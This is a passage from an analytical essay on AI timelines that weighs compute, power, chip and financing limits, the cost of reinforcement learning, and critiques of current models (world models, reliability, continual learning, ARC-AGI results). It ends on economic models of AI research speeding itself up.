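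Reports from inside OpenAI are consistent with these tests. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few employees' recollections of their own work, but they suggest that the human lead in judgment has begun to narrow in at least one area.

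### The trial with software developers

Success rates leave out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes, all of which a randomised trial can include. In 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source programmers to work on software they already knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an automated summary of METR's website. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

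At about the same time, METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then available. So a model could complete about half of the hour-long tasks in a test and still slow down an expert working in familiar code. The trial is good evidence that this gap existed in early 2025, but the tools have changed so much since then that it is nearly worthless as evidence about the agents of late 2026.

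When METR tried to repeat the experiment, better tools had created a problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers' expectations of a speed-up had affected which tasks entered the study. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If she keeps the five that AI would speed up out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving.

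Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a programmer runs three agents at once, and each takes two hours on a job she could do in one, every job appears to take twice as long, but she gets three hours' work done in two. Both problems can make AI look less helpful than it is. METR is therefore considering other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. That would be closer to OpenAI's approach and would raise the same doubts about whether an AI classifier can tell good work from bad.

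## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing as fast

Even if the tests measure real progress, much of it came from inputs that cannot keep multiplying. AI companies use several times more computing power every year, partly by taking over chips, electricity and engineers that used to serve other purposes. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global problems, argues that at current growth rates AI will absorb a huge share of all three by 2032. After that, AI's computing power could grow only as fast as the world builds chip factories and improves chips. On this view, AGI either arrives between about 2028 and 2032 or takes much longer.

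### Training compute and power

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 25 times GPT-4's total, consistent with fourfold growth a year. Companies disclose so little that outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs have kept to the trend since then.

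In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether fourfold growth could last until the end of the decade. It would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's. The study estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
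| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The limit in the last row arises because some training steps have to wait for others, so past a certain point extra chips stop saving time. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible.

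Epoch based its estimate of the power needed on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 4 × 10²⁵ operations and 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as many operations. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Power would therefore rise by a factor of 5,000/(4 × 2 × 3), or about 200, to roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so it has enough electricity in total. Supplying one site with several gigawatts is harder, and the alternative is to split a run between distant sites.

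So far the study's forecasts look cautious. It described campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts as likely by 2030, and Epoch AI already lists one of about 1.1 gigawatts, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The study also allowed about 30 gigawatts for all American AI data centres in 2030. OpenAI alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. That forecast may not be met. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

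### Chips, and who gets them

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia processor used as the standard unit for counting AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

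Even at this lower rate, there should be enough chips for a 2030 training run. If the world's stock also grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach nearly 800 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029. The 2024 study assumed that a single run might use 100 million. Memory supply could still slow production. The study identified high-bandwidth memory as one of two bottlenecks in chipmaking, and according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

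The leading companies' own growth is less secure, because their compute has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. It and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Start at 20 per cent, and let the pair quadruple their compute each year while the total grows 2.5 times:

| End of | Share of world AI compute |
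|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% |
| 2026 | 32% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 82% |
| 2029 | 131% |

The last row is impossible, so their growth has to slow by 2029 at the latest. Epoch's illustration assumed that the world total would triple each year, which moves that date to about 2031. Google, Meta and xAI want the same chips, so in practice the slowdown would begin earlier.

Epoch does not expect progress to stop when that happens, because a company with a fixed budget still adds chips every year, and the chips keep improving. But to keep growing fourfold once they had used up the slack, the leading companies would need the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. If the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to spend over $4 trillion in 2029, or about 12 per cent of American output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth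 dramatically. Believers in the superintelligence scenario expect it to, so this limit would matter only if they had overestimated how useful AI will be by about 2028.

### What a single run would cost

The cost of one training run can be projected from three numbers. Take $500 million as the cost of a leading run in early 2026, in line with the "hundreds of millions" in the *International AI Safety Report*. Let compute grow fivefold a year. Epoch finds that chips have historically delivered about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year, so the cost grows by 5/1.3, or about 3.85 times. After n years it is:

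cost = $0.5 billion × 3.85ⁿ

American output is about $33 trillion a year.

| Years from early 2026 | Cost of one run | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7 billion | 0.02% |
| 3 | $28 billion | 0.09% |
| 4 | $109 billion | 0.3% |
| 5 | $421 billion | 1.3% |
| 6 | $1.6 trillion | 4.9% |

The cost of the run reaches 1 per cent of output after ln(660)/ln(3.85), or 4.8 years, which is late 2030. The starting figure makes little difference. If a run already costs $1 billion, the date is only six months earlier. If compute grows fourfold a year, the date is a year later. If computation stopped getting cheaper, the date would be about nine months earlier. That could happen in the short term, since Epoch reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

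A company also has to pay for the data centre before the run begins, although it can use the building and chips for years afterwards. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Because chips have also improved, the cost has risen only 2.5-fold a year. At that pace the largest site would cost 1 per cent of US output within about two and a half years. In an April 2025 paper, Epoch used an older, slower trend to project that the leading machine would cost $200 billion in June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

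### Whether anyone will pay

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

A trillion dollars would be another record, but only 37 per cent more than this year's total, which would be a slowdown. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, new computing capacity would grow about 1.8 times instead of 2.5 times. Growth would be faster with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, if it really increases its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, as Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports. Spending by the five companies would then grow by 56 per cent, and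 new capacity would double. In 2025 capacity grew faster than it would have if calculated this way, so it may do so again.

The four companies have used up nearly all the cash that used to pay for this. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Shareholders have reacted, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. But some of the next few years' spending is hard to cancel, as Google alone has $924 billion in future purchase commitments.

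Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. The large data-centre companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at a harder case, Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of investment in November 2025 when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided nearly all of that sum. The largest deal works like this:

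1. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion and buys Google-designed chips.
2. It leases the chips to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading companies' growth. This seems right for 2027, especially since Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. There is less reason to think companies could raise the trillions that later years would require. Lenders provided only 13 per cent of the money without a guarantee, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt both Anthropic and Broadcom, weakening the guarantee just when lenders were most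 likely to need it.

### Running out of text

Pre-training also needs text, but the amount needed grows more slowly than compute. Under the Chinchilla recipe, model size and training text grow in equal proportion, so a run with five times the compute needs only about 2.2 times (√5) as much text. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run on the scale of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 820 trillion.

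*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by half by 2030. Much of this text is repetitive or badly written, but developers can train on good text more than once, and images, video and audio might triple the supply. Taking all this into account, Epoch AI estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. If the need for text grows by a factor of 2.2 each year from 41 trillion tokens in mid-2025, it will pass the low estimate in 2028 and the high one in 2033. Data could therefore run short before power does, or it could turn out not to limit growth this decade.

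One way around the limit is synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models. Epoch suspects that this could add a great deal but offers no firm estimate. The value of synthetic data depends on whether anyone can separate good output from bad. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can reject errors, and DeepSeek's results showed that reinforcement learning can work without human-written examples of reasoning. Most other fields have no such checker, so a shortage of human text would hold AI back most in the fields where it is already weakest.

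### Longer thinking and costly lessons

Reinforcement learning uses an enormous amount of compute for what it teaches. In pre-training, the model gets a correction after every token, but in reinforcement learning on a checkable task, it may write a million tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information, and less if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pre-training.

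Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare the benefit of more reinforcement learning with that of more inference compute, which lets a model think for longer. To match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, OpenAI had to increase reinforcement learning by a factor of about 10,000. An essay version, *How well does RL scale?*, extends the comparison to the jumps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute gives the same improvement as 100 times more pre-training. Matching another such jump would therefore take a million times more reinforcement learning, because it needs twice as many factors of ten as inference.

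Such increases were possible at first because companies were starting from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by 100 only doubles the total cost of training, but multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger. Letting models think for longer also brought a large, easy gain at first, and 80,000 Hours reports that it accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models. Unlike training, it also costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will require models to think for many times longer, at many times the price.

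This is the best version of the claim that recent progress cannot last, but there are several good replies to it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the price of a given level of ability falls fast. 80,000 Hours reports that Epoch puts the fall at five to ten times a year. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to do well on the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test in late 2024, and $11 per question a year later. If longer thinking makes a new ability 30 times as expensive, a fall this fast cancels the increase in 18 months to two years. That is a short wait for most customers, but it matters more to a company that wants to automate its research with the newest model, because it has to pay the launch price.

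Epoch also considers Ord's data on reinforcement learning limited. It comes from early models such as o1 and o3, and training methods have improved since. Some researchers told 80,000 Hours that his comparison misses the main benefit of reinforcement learning, which is that it made long programming tasks possible. They said older models failed at these tasks however long they had to think. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue, Chen and colleagues, who found that models without reinforcement learning catch up with those that have it if they get hundreds of attempts, though they tested much shorter problems.

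Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that inference bills have risen partly because models now take on larger tasks. A program that takes a person a week should cost more to write than one that takes an hour. It would be worrying if models needed ever more compute for the same task, or cost more than the wages of the people they replace. Redwood thinks most recent progress does not depend on either.

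Progress in 2026 is also evidence against an early slowdown. The leading score on Epoch's index kept rising at about 14 points a year, and METR's new tasks gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, although many people in the industry had expected slower progress that year after seeing analyses like Ord's. Either reinforcement learning became more efficient or companies found other ways to turn compute into ability, as they had before. Ord may still be right about the direction, because demand for inference is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can generate grows three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that, if so, the best models will become more expensive while most users move to smaller ones.

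### How much better methods can contribute

If compute grows more slowly, more of the progress has to come from efficiency, and estimates of how fast that improves are far apart:

| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute for a given performance (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times |
| Training gains that experiments could trace to known inventions, after the Transformer | about 1.8 times |
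| Price of running a model at a given level of ability | 5 to 10 times |
| The same, for single benchmark milestones | 9 to 900 times |

The first two rows convert figures from the section on GPT-2 to GPT-4 into yearly rates. They differ because Ho's team counted everything that improved in published models, while the second estimate covers only inventions that researchers could isolate in small models, and is probably too low.

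The prices in the last two rows reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better methods. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices for openly available models, which many companies can compete to offer, fell more slowly and more evenly than prices overall. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the milestone chosen, because the price of reaching a score can fall a long way if only one expensive model could reach it last year.

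Another reason not to treat a falling price as a substitute for compute is that developers often make a cheap model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a more capable model that somebody has to build first. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that prices for a given score have fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. The training estimates of roughly two to three times a year are the relevant ones for forecasting what the best model will be able to do.

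### What a slowdown would do, and when

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much would change if compute grew more slowly. Epoch's index has risen in a fairly straight line while effective compute has multiplied, so assume that ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If c is the yearly growth in training compute and a the yearly gain in efficiency, the pace of progress is proportional to ln(c × a). The ranges below use 2.8 and 1.8 for a, and take 14 index points a year and a four-month doubling of METR's time horizon as the current pace:

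| Growth in compute | Pace compared with now | Index points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 100% | 14 | 4 months |
| 2.5 times | 68 to 74% | about 10 | 5 to 6 months |
| 1.3 times | 38 to 49% | 5 to 7 | 8 to 11 months |

In the middle row, the leading companies' compute grows only as fast as chip sales do today. The index would then rise almost as slowly as it did between GPT-4 and o1, a period few people at the time would have called a standstill. The bottom row, where compute grows only as fast as chips improve, is closer to what sceptics have in mind. Three years of progress would then take six to eight. Even this may be optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new methods, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly too. On the other hand, AI that did useful research would speed progress up.

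A slowdown is unlikely to show before 2028 unless investors lose confidence. Companies have already ordered much of the capacity for 2027, and the leading developers can still increase their share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend could break earlier. The objection therefore greatly weakens a forecast that needs today's pace to last until 2032, but has little bearing on a forecast of superintelligence in 2027.

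A slowdown would appear in spending and chip sales before it appeared in test scores. Epoch allows three to six months between the sale of a chip and its first use, and two to nine months for a large training run. So a fall in orders would take roughly 5 to 15 months to affect a new model, and longer if the company spent extra time on post-training.

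## Whether today's systems lack abilities that superintelligence needs

More computing power won't produce superintelligence if language models lack an ability that scale cannot supply. Several prominent researchers think such an ability is missing, though they disagree about which one. If one of them is right, nobody can predict the arrival of superintelligence by extending a trend, because it depends on a discovery that could come next year or in thirty years.

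### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks language models lack a model of the world that they can plan with. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that would have one. One part predicts, in abstract terms, how a situation would change after each possible action. Another compares many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome before the machine acts. A person planning a trip to the airport does roughly this, without picturing every step on the stairs. A language model produces one token after another. LeCun also argues that a model can't learn how objects behave from text, because text contains too little information about it.

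In talks he has also offered a short calculation. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending an answer off course, and the model never recovers, the answer stays right for 1,000 tokens with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and for 10,000 tokens with probability 0.005 per cent. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and outside checkers catch others. If each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's Riemann proof had had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody could fix, the proof would have come out right about once in 24 million attempts.

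The claim about world models has held up better. It would be weakened if a system built on a language model could explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves and plan there as well as a person. This has arguably happened in simple video games, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below suggest, but not in the physical world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

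### Reliability

Gary Marcus thinks the missing ability is applying explicit rules. Someone who knows the rule for long multiplication can use it on any two numbers, but a network that learned multiplication from examples may fail without warning on an unusual pair. He proposes combining networks with symbolic software, which follows rules exactly.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that METR's best-known chart requires a model to succeed only half the time, and that nobody has the data for 95 or 99 per cent. If models succeeded that often across varied work, with nobody checking each result, that would count against his argument. The figures from inside OpenAI give him some support, because the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time seems to have barely grown between March and October.

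Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and other software around the model, and calls this a vindication of his approach. He may be right, but this weakens his argument as an objection to superintelligence, because a superintelligent system could get its answers from programs that the network runs as well as from the network's weights. His argument is strongest where no such program exists, as with business plans.

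### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus a little experience, into skill at tasks its developers did not foresee. On his view, language models mostly retrieve and combine procedures from their training, and cannot put together a new one on the spot. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

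Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. Counting sensory input would narrow the gap, but he argues that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less of it.

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so scale might seem able to close the gap. Patel used the Chinchilla formula to argue that it can't, and the refitted version of the formula leads to the same conclusion. Chinchilla's model and text penalties were 0.081 and 0.075, or 0.156 together. An infinitely large model would have no model penalty, so its text penalty could rise to 0.156 without changing the loss. Because the text penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.366, the amount of text needed would fall by a factor of:

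(0.156 / 0.075)^(1/0.366) ≈ 7.4

Even an infinitely large model would therefore need about 190 billion tokens, nearly 1,000 times as many as a person gets. The comparison is rough, since language models know far more facts than any person and predict text better. But it is still good evidence that making the same kind of model bigger won't let it learn from as little text as a person does, though it isn't evidence about other training methods.

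### ARC-AGI and its three versions

Chollet's argument would be weaker if a model could master new kinds of problem with about as little experience as people need. He published a test of this, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend a line until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. With ten colours, a 10 by 10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so guessing is hopeless. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, which limits how much memorised answers can help.

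People find most ARC-AGI puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the test, reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles of version 1. For version 2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. At least some untrained people can therefore solve each version 2 puzzle, but a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still have qualified.

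| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% | o3: 88% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | almost saturated by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The games test four abilities, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen next, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. Two of these are close to what LeCun says language models lack. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent shortly after the test came out. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent,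 and Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July.

GPT-6 Astra got its two scores on the same day, 3 September. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. Willison notes that the higher score also cost less to get, $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

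Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW corrected its own coverage, pointing out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8.

### Whether the gap closed or companies engineered it away

OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the benchmark. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes a more impressive result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Brute-force trial and error would have taken many more actions. On this reading, Astra can learn a new game as efficiently as people can, and the Standard harness partly hid this ability by making the model discard its reasoning between moves.

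The other reading is that AI companies train for each version once they know what it looks like. Hidden test puzzles stop a model from memorising answers, but a company can still generate thousands of similar puzzles to train on. The OpenAI o3 model that did so well on version 1 had trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The strongest evidence for this reading is that scores fell when each new version appeared. If the models that could solve most of version 2 had become generally good at learning new tasks, they should have managed more than 1 per cent of version 3.

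That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't. Models will therefore score near zero on any new version at first, however general they have become. Version 3 also tests acting over many moves, which the earlier grid puzzles did not, so a model could have become much better at finding rules and still failed the games.

The most reasonable conclusion lies between the two readings. Training on similar games probably helped Astra a great deal, but it still had to discover the rules of each hidden game by playing it, which is part of what Chollet said was missing. It doesn't follow that Astra could learn a trade as efficiently. TNW quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI". The lifetime of the versions has shrunk from five years to about one and then to less than six months, which fits either reading because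 both the models and the companies' methods of preparing them have improved.

Games that nobody designed as an AI test would be harder to prepare for. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop. He also expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed by then. If both predictions come true, the argument that AI systems lack world models will be much weaker.

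### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) gave the best-known version of another objection in his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast and rated them 5 out of 10 at simple language tasks. A human editor would have started no better but would have improved. Patel calls the missing ability continual learning, which means building up knowledge from experience after training. A model's weights stay fixed once a company releases it, so it doesn't carry over what it picks up in one session to the next.

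Patel compared correcting a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. He expected the same problem with models that store summaries of their work, and had seen Claude Code undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. His objection would fail if an AI video editor understood his preferences after six months as well as a human employee would. He put the chance of that happening by 2032 at 50%.

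Better memory raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points with the weights unchanged, so software around a model can partly substitute for continual learning. But the games are short, while six months in an office, at 2,000 words an hour, amounts to about two million words. A summary has to leave out nearly all of them before it is clear which will matter later.

In a reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference between how models and people learn is one of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, he said, but they are improving at both. He also thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that most AI failures have other causes. In programming, for example, agents at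 the time were confused too often.

An AI that learns less from each attempt than a person does could still be useless as a colleague. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten imagined one that learns 100 times more slowly than a person and so needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of 5 or 10. For common tasks, thousands of copies could pool their experience, and each would need only one demonstration. Patel himself expected such pooling to make a true continual learner enormously powerful. Pooling would not help an AI learn one podcaster's tastes, because only he can demonstrate them.

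Updating a model's weights during use can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has started a company to build agents that learn continually, so he has a commercial interest in being right. A cure that works in research models also might not work at the scale of GPT-6.

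### Judgment

Another objection is that training on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work that needs judgment. When reasoning models arrived, people in the industry hoped it would, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* lists disappointment on this point as one reason AGI forecasts moved later during 2025. On this view, today's systems lack a mechanism that turns skill at mathematics into skill at deciding what is worth doing. If a model trained further only on mathematics and code became much better at choosing research projects, that would be strong evidence against the objection.

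Companies' spending suggests that AI models transfer skills poorly. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that companies buy separate training environments to teach an AI model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A person who had mastered one program would not need separate training for the next. Patel argued that if AI that could learn this way were close, the current training would be "doomed", because the AI would pick up the skills at work.

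AI abilities still seemed uneven in late 2026. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, he judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways. These are one user's impressions, but they are consistent with METR's tests of judgment, in which the newest models only approached a passing standard.

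Some skills have transferred. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models are now useful in many other fields. The objection is therefore more plausible as a claim about how fast judgment improves than as a claim that it can't improve.

### Whether a new method would arrive in time

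The history of earlier supposed limits on AI supports the optimists. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. However, researchers overcame limits fastest in fields where a program can check the answer, so mathematics is a poor guide to how long the remaining limits will last. People are also more likely to remember the limits that researchers overcame than the ones that have lasted for decades.

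A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that if scaling stalled, every large AI company would start looking for a new approach at the same time. They would have far more money and computing power than the researchers who developed the Transformer had, but nobody can say how much adding people speeds up the search for an unknown idea.

A missing ability might delay superintelligence for years, but superintelligence could then arrive very quickly once someone discovered how to supply it. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person with a similar amount of computation, a company could immediately run it with over 3,000 times as much.

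### Why Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He cites METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics influenced him most.

Patel still thinks that models can't learn on the job. In replies to critics two weeks later, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he no longer thinks models need that ability first. He now thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that models are good at, because researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. Automated researchers could then find the missing learning methods themselves. Someone who had worked on *AI 2027* had made the same argument in a reply to his 2025 essay,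 saying that an invention that seems likely to come in 2032 could arrive years earlier if AI were doing the research.

Patel also responds to Cindy Wu's argument that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't game. He says good measurements already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters a new video game. Neither is as good as he suggests. Researchers can't tell from a lower loss which abilities have improved, and the history of ARC-AGI shows that a test of new games becomes hard to interpret once companies start training for it. But automated researchers would not need perfect measurements, since human researchers have made great progress without them.

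Others have changed their views less. According to Patel's account of the November debate, Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think even a 20 per cent chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

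## Models of AI research speeding itself up

Patel's new forecast depends on automated researchers finding what today's models lack. The mathematician I. J. Good made the bolder claim in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The explosion might not happen if improvements become harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. Economists had already modeled these two opposing effects to explain long-run economic growth.

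### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute a given result requires. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
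- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises.
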